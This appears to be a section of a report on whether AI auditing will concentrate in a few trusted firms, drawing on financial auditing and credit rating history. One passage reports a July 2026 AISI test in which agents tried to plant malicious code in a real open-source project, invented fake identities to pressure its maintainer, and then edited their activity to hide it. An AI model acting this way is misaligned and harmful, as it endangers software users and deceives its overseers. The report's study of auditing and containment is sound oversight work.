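Legal accountability is also hard to automate. An AI model can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, so a person or firm has to take legal responsibility for any report it writes, as an accounting firm does in SOC 2. The firm's signature is valuable only if the firm would face consequences for signing a bad report, and the White House accord does nothing to ensure that.

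Which auditors would benefit depends on what remains scarce. If skill is scarcest, METR and the other specialists are in a strong position. If legal accountability matters more, a large accounting firm has an advantage because it can pay larger damages. If auditors most need developers' permission to examine their systems, developers can largely choose which auditors succeed.

Customers would still need a reason to believe a particular firm's audit. If 100 firms offered the same excellent AI auditor, an insurer reading one firm's report couldn't easily tell whether that firm had given the AI all the files, let it run to the end and reported what it found. The insurer would probably prefer a report from a firm it already trusted.

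## Why trust tends to gather in a few auditors

The insurer will prefer one firm's report only if it has some reason to think that firm more honest or more competent than its rivals. Economists who study accounting have two main explanations of why large auditors get this trust. One is that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from a false report. The other is that leading auditors keep outspending one another on quality, which leaves room for only a few of them. If either explanation holds for AI, it supports the forecast's third and fourth premises, that buyers rely on reputation and that a few auditors hold most of it. The first explanation fits frontier AI poorly because there are very few clients to audit. The second may fit better, but it is too early to tell.

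### Future earnings as a bond

DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) defines the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both finds a problem and reports it. The argument is mainly about reporting. An auditor who hides a problem to please one client could lose all the others if the truth comes out. The future earnings from those clients therefore work like a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught.

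Simunic and Stein (1986) explain where these earnings come from in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Auditors competing for a new client charge less than the first audit costs them. They recover the loss from later fees that exceed their costs, but only while the client stays.

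Suppose each client brings a surplus of 2 a year, and the auditor values money a year from now at 0.9 of its value today. The future surplus from one client is worth:

2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9³ + … = (2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 18

An auditor with 40 clients has 720 at risk, and one with 2 clients has 36. Suppose a false report brings a one-off gain of 50 but is certain to be exposed, and every client then leaves. The large auditor would lose 670 overall, while the small one would come out 14 ahead.

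Exposure is rarely certain, though. The large auditor's expected loss exceeds 50 only if the chance of exposure is above about 7%. In the earlier example of the careful and careless auditors, one missed flaw in twenty caused visible harm within a year. If the chance of exposure is likewise 5%, the large auditor's expected loss is only 36, so it would still profit from lying. It would need 56 clients for lying to become unprofitable. The bond therefore depends on somebody catching bad audits as well as on the auditor's size.

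Simunic and Stein raise two objections. When they wrote, nobody had demonstrated that auditing has a significant learning curve, and without one the surplus might not exist. They also find the link between the size of the bond and the chance of finding a problem very vague. An auditor with 720 at risk has good reason to report the problems it finds, but it may be no better at finding them.

AI auditing plausibly has a learning curve. If METR returns to Anthropic next year, it will already know how the company's monitoring works and whom to interview. But developers change their models and tools quickly, so some of that knowledge will be out of date. A more serious objection is that even an honest auditor can find it very hard to detect a model's hidden abilities or a gap in the monitoring.

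The bond also depends on clients punishing dishonesty, but some might prefer a lenient auditor. Quartz describes a study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of 358 American audit firms over 13 years. For each serious flaw a firm reported in a client's internal controls, the firm's client growth was 2.2% lower on average. Firms that reported flaws also had revenue growth 8% lower than competitors that did not. An auditor can therefore lose business by gaining a reputation for strictness. The third premise holds best when insurers, customers or regulators push the developer towards an auditor they trust. If nobody does, the developer may care more about whether the auditor is easy to work with.

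### Why a bigger market may not have more leading auditors

DeAngelo took the size of auditors as given. Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic (2016), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality Revisited*, criticise this assumption and try to explain how a few auditors became so large. They use the economist John Sutton's theory of sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Sutton developed the theory from studies of food and drink markets in six countries.

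Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a short version of the theory. Let S be the total fees in the market each year, N the number of firms and σ the fixed cost of taking part, which is expressed here per year. In the simplest case, each firm receives S/N in fees and keeps a fraction 1/N of them after running costs. Firms enter until what they keep only just covers the fixed cost:

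S/N² = σ, so N = √(S/σ)

Total fees have to quadruple for the number of firms to double. If σ is $1 million, for example, a market with $4 million in fees supports two firms, and one with $16 million supports four.

Sutton adds that firms choose part of their fixed costs. In a large enough market, an auditor can win clients by spending more on training, software or its brand, and its rivals have to respond. Economists call these costs endogenous because they result from competition. When fees grow, the leading auditors put the extra money into this spending, so the number of leading auditors does not grow.

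The table below assumes that this race starts once yearly fees reach $16 million, and that the cost of further improving quality rises at a rate that keeps the number of leading firms at four.

| Yearly fees | Firms if the fixed cost stays at $1 million | Firms in a quality race | Fixed cost per firm in the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 million | 2 | 2 | $1 million |
| $16 million | 4 | 4 | $1 million |
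| $64 million | 8 | 4 | $4 million |
| $400 million | 20 | 4 | $25 million |

Four firms is not a general limit. More firms survive if the cost of improving quality rises more steeply, and in Ford and Stern's example the number of firms slowly falls as the market grows. They also show that buyers can gain from this kind of concentration, because quality rises by more than the price. This is less reassuring in auditing, because Sirois and colleagues count spending on perceived quality as part of the competition, and an outsider who can't judge an audit may not know whether the money went on better methods or a better-known name.

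There is reasonable evidence for the theory in other industries. In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) found support for most of its predictions. The minimum level of concentration was higher in markets with endogenous sunk costs, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew. Sirois and colleagues cite Penno and Walther, who compared local American markets and found that auditing was more concentrated than law or advertising, especially in the largest markets. If entry costs were constant, the largest markets should have been the least concentrated.

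Sirois and colleagues also explain why small accounting firms survive. They divide clients into a share θ that values higher quality and can afford it, and a share 1 − θ that wants only a standard audit. The leading firms compete for the first group's fees, θS, while many small firms serve everyone else at prices close to their running costs. The forecast for AI auditing is very similar, with a tier of cheap, interchangeable auditors alongside a few trusted ones.

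Whether AI follows the same pattern depends on θ. Suppose yearly fees reach $64 million, but 90% of that comes from developers who want something like Ash's two-day test. That leaves $6.4 million for deep audits. With a fixed cost of $1 million, the deep-audit market would support two firms, and in the table's example it would be too small to start a race. A vague mandate could therefore leave deep auditing concentrated simply because few developers buy it.

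### What it costs to become a frontier auditor

The market for frontier audits may already be this small. The White House accord's six signatories might spend $6 million a year on AAL-2 audits, which would support only two firms with the same fixed cost. The real fixed cost is uncertain, but it includes at least secure facilities, scarce staff, liability insurance and safe containment of tests.

A developer won't show its secrets to an auditor that can't protect them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending. A newcomer would need similar protection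 before its first deep audit.

Staff may be harder to get than equipment. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills needed for a strict system such as one proposed in Massachusetts, where auditors would get models in advance and could question the companies. Training more people may take longer than many realise.

AI can do some of the reading, but this is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to analyse the evidence, and OpenAI had to raise METR's limit on model use tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. A small auditor would need either a lot of money or a very cooperative developer to do the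 same.

Liability cover is the hardest of these costs to estimate because little public information exists on what AI auditors pay for it. The potential claims are large compared with the fees. Reynolds and Francis (2000) observed in *Does Size Matter?* that a claim for a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded a year's worldwide revenue at any of the five largest accounting firms. A specialist firm with 20 staff could pay only a tiny part of such a claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would give auditors legal protection if they act in good faith and follow established practice. These would make entry cheaper, but overly broad protection would also reduce the penalty for a bad audit.

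### The July 2026 test at AISI

Containment has become a much more obvious cost since July, when the UK's AISI found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents had to solve hacking exercises in a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

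The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. Its security team noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has over 100 technical staff. An auditor with 15 would struggle to take several teams off other work, and might lose its clients during a two-month pause. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm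 whether or not a model behaves as expected, which is a demanding standard for a newcomer.

Free software can reduce the cost. AISI (2026) has released tools that include a kit for building sandboxes, the sealed environments in which evaluators run agents. But better sandbox software alone wouldn't have prevented the July incident. It happened because AISI had chosen to allow internet access and hadn't reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, not because an agent escaped from a sandbox.

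The cost of containment also differs from the costs in Sutton's theory because it rises mainly with the models' abilities, regardless of what rival auditors spend. But it can likewise keep the number of auditors from growing with the market. If yearly fees grow from $6 million to $24 million while the fixed cost rises from $1 million to $4 million, the market supports two firms before and after.

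If containment is the main obstacle to having more auditors, a government could help firms enter by opening a shared, secure test facility. Lower set-up costs would help much less in a quality race, because the leaders would still have to match one another's other spending. There are a few signs of a race. For example, Apollo Research says it has spent the last couple of months taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, a role that METR already had. But auditors may be seeking better access simply because the work now requires it.

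### How having few clients shrinks the bond

DeAngelo's large auditor had 40 clients, but only six companies signed the accord. If one auditor worked for all six and earned the same surplus from each as before, its bond would be 108. That is more than the 50 it could gain from a false report, but honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 46%.

Higher fees would help against a fixed bribe. They wouldn't help if the developer simply threatened to leave after an unfavourable report. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth v in future surplus, and the chance of exposure is p. If it reports honestly, it loses one client and keeps (n − 1)v. If it lies, it keeps all its clients unless somebody exposes it, so it expects (1 − p)nv. Honesty pays better when:

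p > 1/n

An auditor with 40 clients has a financial reason to stay honest only if the chance of exposure is above 2.5%. With six clients the chance has to be above about 17%, and with two, above 50%. The level of fees doesn't affect these thresholds, because higher fees make the threatening client and the other clients more valuable alike. If clients differ in size, the chance of exposure has to exceed the threatening client's share of the auditor's future surplus, so an auditor facing a threat from a developer that provides 60% of its surplus would need a chance above 60%.

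Accounting firms may have a similar problem inside their local offices. Reynolds and Francis found that each Big Five firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies the firm audited, while the average client of a local office made up about 8% of that office's total. Yet the offices were no more lenient towards their larger clients. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, the relatively larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive.

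Reynolds and Francis attribute this strictness to fear of lawsuits and damage to the firm's reputation, both greater risks when a prominent client fails. This is encouraging for AI, since frontier developers are among the most prominent clients an auditor could have. But a Big Five office also had to consider the firm's thousands of other clients, and investors could sue the firm. A small AI evaluator has no such client base to protect, and it is less clear who could sue it successfully.

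A large consulting or accounting firm could enter AI auditing with its existing business already at stake. If a false report on one developer would lose it hundreds of clients elsewhere, it might have enough reason to report honestly even with only six AI clients. This works only if those other clients care about the scandal, and if the firm doesn't earn more from selling the developer's products than it stands to lose.

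### Non-profits, specialists and several auditors at once

The bond argument barely applies to non-profits. METR takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens, so its surplus per client is roughly zero, however many developers it audits. It also has less to gain from a false report. But it could lose its donors, its staff and its access to developers. Donors and staff who care about safety would probably leave if METR lied, while a developer might withdraw access if METR was too harsh. The risk of losing donors could be a strong deterrent to lying, even for a non-profit that audits a single developer. So the bond argument gives no reason for trust in non-profits to gather in the largest one, although those with generous donors still have an advantage in covering the fixed costs.

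Government institutes don't depend on clients' fees either. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm was severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Trust could therefore gather in a public institute even without DeAngelo's bond, at least for the most sensitive tests.

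Specialisation can keep more private auditors in business. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists work together in consortia or as subcontractors. A biology specialist then doesn't have to outspend a deception specialist. OpenAI's four assessors fit this pattern, but they may not compete with one another. If each is the only credible choice for its subject, OpenAI can't easily replace any of them.

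Using several auditors can also make a false report riskier for the auditor who issues it. Suppose two auditors check the same monitoring system, and each has a 30% chance of finding and publishing a flaw that the other has hidden. That is well above the 17% chance of exposure at which an auditor with six equal clients becomes better off being honest. However, the check works only if the auditors' subjects overlap. A biology specialist is unlikely to notice that a deception specialist has hidden something, so specialization, which supports the most auditors, may provide the fewest cross-checks.

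### What would show the premises to be wrong

If buyers don't rely on reputation, the auditor's name should make little difference. An insurer would charge Birch the same premium whether METR or an unknown firm had done its six-month audit, and an auditor caught issuing a false report would keep most of its clients. Buyers might also find a good substitute for reputation, such as a public record of what the auditor saw and for how long. The third premise would then be wrong even though buyers cared a lot about quality.

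If reputation doesn't gather in a few auditors, the number of firms leading deep audits should rise as spending grows. If the fixed cost stays constant, an increase in yearly fees from $6 million to $24 million should take the market from two firms to about four, and newcomers should win some of the most important contracts. Sirois and colleagues add that if the leading firms hold their positions because each serves a separate niche, they should be able to keep them without spending ever more on their methods.

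The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed so far. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, but both also chose other evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December to appoint an auditor. If most of them also choose METR, the premise will look stronger. If they choose four different auditors, that would be weak evidence against it, because METR may not have enough staff to audit everyone who asks.

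## Evidence from financial auditing

Financial auditing already has the two tiers forecast for AI auditing. Four firms audit nearly all large public companies, while hundreds of others compete for smaller clients. The top tier has been stable for over 20 years, but it is less clear that reputation created this tier or that having it made audits worse.

### How eight firms became four

In the 1980s, a large company could choose its auditor from the "Big Eight". GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the agency that conducts investigations for the US Congress, explains how that number halved:

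- **1989:** Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young to form what is now EY, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross to form what is now Deloitte. Six firms remained.
- **1998:** Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand to form PwC, leaving five.
- **2002:** Arthur Andersen collapsed, leaving Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

People involved in the mergers told GAO that their firms wanted to follow clients abroad, gain industry expertise, and spread the cost of computer systems and training over more work. This fits the theory that rising fixed costs limit the number of leading auditors. But people whose firms had merged to gain market power would probably not have said so to a government agency.

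Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in an accounting scandal in 2001. The Justice Department indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. Many clients left before the firm was convicted. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had no business left.

GAO traced 1,085 former Andersen clients that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002. About 87% went to one of the four remaining large firms. Only one company with assets above $5 billion chose a smaller auditor.

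Andersen's fall supports the forecast's third premise, because clients abandoned an auditor that had lost its reputation. But they also had a legal reason to leave. A firm convicted of a felony can't audit companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so even a client that trusted its Andersen team needed a replacement.

### Large clients and small clients

In 1988, the top four firms audited 63% of American public companies' total sales and the next four audited 35%. By 2002, the top four audited 99%, and GAO put the market's HHI at 2,566. The market for small companies then moved the other way, as GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) shows:

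| Client's yearly revenue | Share audited by the Big Four, 2002 | Share audited by the Big Four, 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $100 million | 44% | 22% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% | 92% |
| Over $1 billion | 98% | 98% |

Among the smallest companies, the HHI fell from 1,400 to about 800. The largest auditors were short of staff after Andersen's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required much more audit work. They dropped some small clients and quoted others fees they would not pay. Smaller auditors gained much of this business because the largest firms no longer wanted it.

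The Big Four collected 94% of American public-company audit fees in 2006. At the end of 2025, they audited companies with about 80% of the US market's value, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The first figure measures fees and the second measures clients' market value, so they don't show that the Big Four's share has fallen.

The best recent figures for Britain come from *Audit market and competition developments* (2025), published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors. The publication covers the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, and the wider group of "public interest entities", which includes other listed companies and many banks and insurers.

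| British clients in 2024 | Big Four's share of audits | Big Four's share of fees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTSE 350 companies | 87% | 98% |
| All public interest entities | 60% | 91% |

For all public interest entities, the HHI based on each firm's share of fees is about 2,150, above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Based on number of audits, the HHI is well below that threshold, since the Big Four contribute only about 970 and the 36 smaller firms that share the rest probably add little.

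Smaller firms raised their share of these audits from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, but they are still rarely hired for the largest audits. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

The change is faster among the smaller companies on London's AIM market. *Big Four’s AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the Big Four's client count in the AIM 100 index fell from 49 to 30 in three years. After regulators fined them for failed audits, the firms shed riskier clients to protect their reputations.

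It is harder for firms to enter the market for large audits. Grant Thornton, the fifth-largest American firm in 2002, withdrew from large British audits after being fined for shortcomings in its work. It is now trying to return, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026).

### Was it reputation?

GAO found that price alone could produce much the same concentration that the fourth premise attributes to reputation. In 2003 it built a model in which companies chose the cheapest auditor regardless of quality or reputation. The model predicted that the Big Four would audit 64% of the companies in the sample, and the actual share was 62.2%. For companies with assets above $250 million, it predicted 96.3%, and the actual share was 97%.

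Reputation may still have mattered, since two different causes can produce the same market shares. But large audits can take hundreds of staff, and a firm that already has them can do the work more cheaply. When GAO asked large companies in 2008 why they were unlikely to use a smaller auditor, 92% said a smaller firm's ability to handle their size and complexity was very important. 65% said the same of reputation or name recognition, and 54% of the expectations of shareholders, banks and other outsiders.

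If AI auditors become dominant mainly because they have enough staff and secure computers, money could help newcomers catch up, but a record of trustworthy reports would take longer to build.

### Effects on fees

Audit fees stayed flat or fell slightly from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, despite the 1989 mergers, and then rose sharply. Between 2000 and 2006, the median fee as a share of assets rose by 334% for companies with revenue under $100 million and by 190% for those above $1 billion. The increase was larger for small companies even though their part of the market became less concentrated after 2002.

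In GAO's 2008 statistical model, extra work appears to be a much larger cause of higher audit fees than market concentration. Large companies in industries where the audit market was 10% more concentrated than average paid about 0.5% more, or $15,000 on a $3 million audit. Companies that had the new Sarbanes-Oxley audit of their internal controls paid about 45% more, or $1.35 million on the same audit.

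The model compares industries, but large companies in nearly every industry choose from the same four firms, so it can't show what those companies would pay if there were still eight. GAO acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether fees were competitive overall.

### Effects on quality

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more worried than GAO. Its 2019 *Statutory Audit Services Market Study* found that the Big Four did 97% of FTSE 350 audits. The CMA blamed poor quality on limited choice, companies choosing their own auditors, and audit practices being inside firms that earned most of their money from other services. It proposed joint audits, among other remedies, but AB magazine reports that the British government has since shelved its long-planned audit reforms.

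The CMA's diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having only four audit firms. Even with 20 firms, auditors would still have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

American inspections allow a more direct comparison between large and small auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created, examines a sample of audits each year. Its most serious category, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. The client's accounts may still have been correct. Jha gives the latest rates:

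| Auditor | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four did best among American firms in both years. The American firms BDO and Grant Thornton also belong to global networks, but Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* puts their 2025 rates in the 30s, so membership of a well-known network doesn't guarantee good work.

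Larger auditors also have larger clients, which tend to have better accounting departments and records. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the audits it inspects aren't a random sample. These differences probably explain part of the gap rather than all of it, but the table alone can't show how much.

The sudden improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) calculates only a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the Big Four's drop. It lists changes in the firms' work, the inspectors' methods and the regulator's attitude as possible explanations. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the PCAOB had a mostly new board and inspection programme by the time it published the firms' reports. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports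 that the PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half in 2025. However, the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly in the same inspections, which general leniency wouldn't explain.

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 8% in 2025 while the number of leading firms stayed at four, so market concentration probably doesn't explain the change.

### BF Borgers and the cheap end of the market

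The large number of auditors serving small companies did not prevent one of the worst failures in the profession. BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, audited mostly small public companies and a few better-known ones, such as Trump Media. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of systematic failures in work used in more than 1,500 filings. The firm had 369 clients with filings between January 2021 and June 2023, and for at least 75% of the filings that used its work, that work fell short of PCAOB standards.

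According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million. The SEC permanently barred both from auditing public companies, and the firm's clients had to find new auditors.

PCAOB inspectors had already criticised the firm's work, but only an SEC investigation established the scale of the problem. The evidence was in working papers that investors never see. More than three years passed between the first affected filings and the firm's closure.

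Economists would expect a credence good to fail this way. A client that mainly needs a signature may not mind a careless audit, so competition rewards the auditor that spends least on the work. The same could happen with certificates for business AI agents.

The BF Borgers case shows that one cheap auditor can sign audits for hundreds of companies before anyone stops it, though it doesn't show that most cheap auditors are frauds.

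### What automation has done so far

The best-known study of AI in auditing is *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* by Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022). They used more than 310,000 CVs to count the AI specialists at the 36 largest American audit firms, and interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest. They then compared firms' investment in AI staff with later results. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference in investment, went with:

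- a 5% lower likelihood that a client had to restate its accounts
- audit fees 0.9% lower
- 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years, and 7.1% fewer after four.

These results are encouraging for quality, though firms that invest in AI may also be better managed in other ways. The small effect on fees is more surprising given the forecast's first premise, because staffing eventually fell much more than fees did. The firms may have kept part of the saving, or spent it on software and specialists. Either way, automation did not make audits of large companies a cheap commodity.

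The study's data come from the 2010s, before language models could read contracts or write code, so the effects could be much larger now. Later evidence is mixed. Law and Shen's *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* used job advertisements and did not find that AI was displacing auditors. In June 2025, a British regulatory review found that the largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting AI for better inspection results.

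It is also unclear whether the largest firms gained most. Fedyk and colleagues found that firms develop AI centrally, which should favour those that can spread the cost over many clients. But their study covered only the 36 largest firms, so it can't show what happened at the hundreds of smaller ones, which can buy software instead of developing it.

Market shares don't show a clear advantage for the leaders either. Britain's smaller firms won a growing share of audits between 2020 and 2024, while the Big Four kept almost all of the FTSE 350 fees. Automation may have helped both groups, or had little effect on who won the work.

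### Too few to fail

The SEC could close BF Borgers because its clients had many other auditors to choose from. Closing KPMG would be much more disruptive. Regulators may hesitate to punish a firm severely enough to put it out of business when only a few firms can do essential work, a problem known as "too few to fail."

If n firms of equal size share a market and one closes, each survivor has to take on 1/(n − 1) more work. That is about 14% more with eight firms, 33% with four, and 100% with two. In 2008 GAO simulated the exit of the smallest Big Four firm, assuming its clients would spread out as Andersen's had. In the simulation, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose from 2,300 to about 3,000.

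If the four large audit firms became three, a large company could have only one or two possible replacements for its auditor. An auditor must be independent, so it can't also provide certain other services to the company it audits. In GAO's survey, 96% of large companies bought some non-audit services from one of the four firms, which could rule that firm out as a replacement.

This problem arose in 2005, when KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters it had sold to wealthy clients. The Justice Department agreed to postpone prosecution, and KPMG paid $456 million. A conviction could well have reduced the Big Four to three, and many observers concluded that prosecutors wanted to avoid another collapse like Arthur Andersen's. KPMG's cooperation may also have influenced the decision.

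Regulators can still impose fines, and the Big Four's retreat from risky AIM companies suggests that these firms take them seriously. But a firm that expects to survive any scandal has less to lose than one that could collapse as Andersen did. Future earnings are therefore a weaker bond for the auditors that investors rely on most.

Lawsuits could also close a firm, even if regulators wanted it to survive. GAO counted at least ten settlements or awards of $100 million or more against audit firms between 1998 and its 2008 report. The largest firms told GAO they couldn't insure against the biggest claims. Some people proposed capping auditors' liability to avoid losing another firm, but critics replied that a cap would reduce the incentive to do careful work.

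### What carries over to AI

Of the patterns in financial auditing, the split between large and small clients probably applies best to AI. Few auditors have the staff, skills and security to examine a frontier developer, just as few can audit a multinational company. A start-up selling a scheduling agent is more like a small public company, with many possible auditors and little reason to pay for an exceptional one. Conflicts of interest would also reduce choice in AI. If only four auditors could examine a developer, and one sold the developer's products while another specialised in the wrong risk, the developer would have only two to choose from.

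AI auditing does not yet have the settled standards that financial auditing has. American accounting rules comprised more than 2,000 separate pronouncements by 2008, and auditing standards set out the evidence an auditor needs, so an inspector can look at a file and decide whether the audit was deficient. Nobody could calculate a comparable deficiency rate for AI auditors today, because people have not agreed on what a sufficient audit of a model's hidden abilities would include.

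The legal mandate is another difference. American public companies have had to buy audits since the 1930s, so Andersen's clients needed a new auditor when it collapsed. If a scandal closed a leading AI auditor, a developer bound only by the White House accord could delay replacing it or choose a less demanding auditor, so rival auditors might gain little from the scandal.

Liability is also much better established in financial auditing than in AI auditing. Investors who lose money can point to false accounts and a fall in the share price, but someone harmed by an AI system might struggle to show that a better audit would have prevented the harm. An AI auditor may therefore be less likely to be held liable, even if the harm it failed to prevent is much greater.

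Each Big Four firm had more than 1,000 public clients in 2006, so it could resign from a troublesome audit far more easily than an AI auditor with two frontier developers as clients. But closing the AI auditor could be less disruptive, because regulators would have to find new auditors for two clients instead of a thousand. That would help only if another auditor had the staff and the developers' permission to take over.

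## Evidence from credit rating agencies

No new firm has joined the top tier of financial auditing since Andersen collapsed, so we can't use auditing to study what happens when a serious competitor arrives. This did happen in credit rating, which Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's dominated until Fitch grew quickly from the late 1990s. There is some evidence that S&P's and Moody's ratings got worse as a result, although later research disputes it.

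### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and lower grades to D, for a debt in default. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are called "investment grade", and lower-rated bonds are called "junk".

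Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, most began charging the issuer, the company or government borrowing the money. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Investors could easily pass on a rating they had bought, so agencies struggled to charge everyone who used it. Charging the issuer solved that problem. In 2008, S&P's fee for most corporate issues was up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

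The new arrangement gave agencies a conflict of interest. Investors deciding whether to buy a bond want an accurate rating, but issuers want a high one because it lowers the interest they pay.

### How regulation guaranteed demand

American regulators gave issuers another reason to buy ratings. From 1936, banks could not buy bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its net capital rule, which sets how much capital securities brokers must hold. The rule counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified, and added four more agencies by 2000. The SEC never defined the term or explained how a new agency could qualify. Congress set up a formal registration process in 2006, and ten agencies were registered as of March 2024.

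Similar rules came to cover insurers, pension funds and money market funds. An issuer that wanted to sell bonds to these investors needed a rating from an approved agency, even if the investors thought the rating was worthless. Agencies therefore had less to lose from poor work than if investors had been free to stop using ratings.

The SEC (2025) gives each agency's share of the ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. The HHIs below follow from those shares.

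| Agency | All ratings | Asset-backed securities | Insurance companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P | 50.0% | 20.2% | 31.6% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 27.5% | 12.3% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| DBRS | 3.0% | 22.9% | 1.0% |
| A.M. Best | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 33.4% |
| Others | 2.4% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| HHI | About 3,670 | About 2,170 | About 2,500 |

All three markets are highly concentrated by the US standard, a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) above 1,800. Government bonds make up 77% of all ratings, and excluding them would lower the overall HHI to about 2,300. A.M. Best has very few ratings in total but leads in insurance, so a specialist can do well against much larger rivals.

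S&P, Moody's and Fitch together had 94% of ratings and 92% of revenue. Their share of ratings was 98.8% in 2007, so competitors have gained share only slowly under formal registration. Britain's market is similarly concentrated. The FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* gives S&P about 35% and Moody's and Fitch about 28% each.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch was founded in 1913 but stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with a European agency in 1997 and bought two more competitors in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

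Becker and Milbourn used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, for example, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. They took Fitch's share of bond ratings in each industry and year as a measure of competition, and checked how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed as it rose. They used data from 1995 to 2006 and looked at quality in three ways:

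- **Rating levels.** When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, companies' ratings were higher by an average of 0.19 notches. That is like upgrading about one company in five by one notch. After adjusting for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, it was about one in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.
- **Agreement with the market.** Ratings explained less of the difference in bonds' yields, the returns that investors demanded for holding them.
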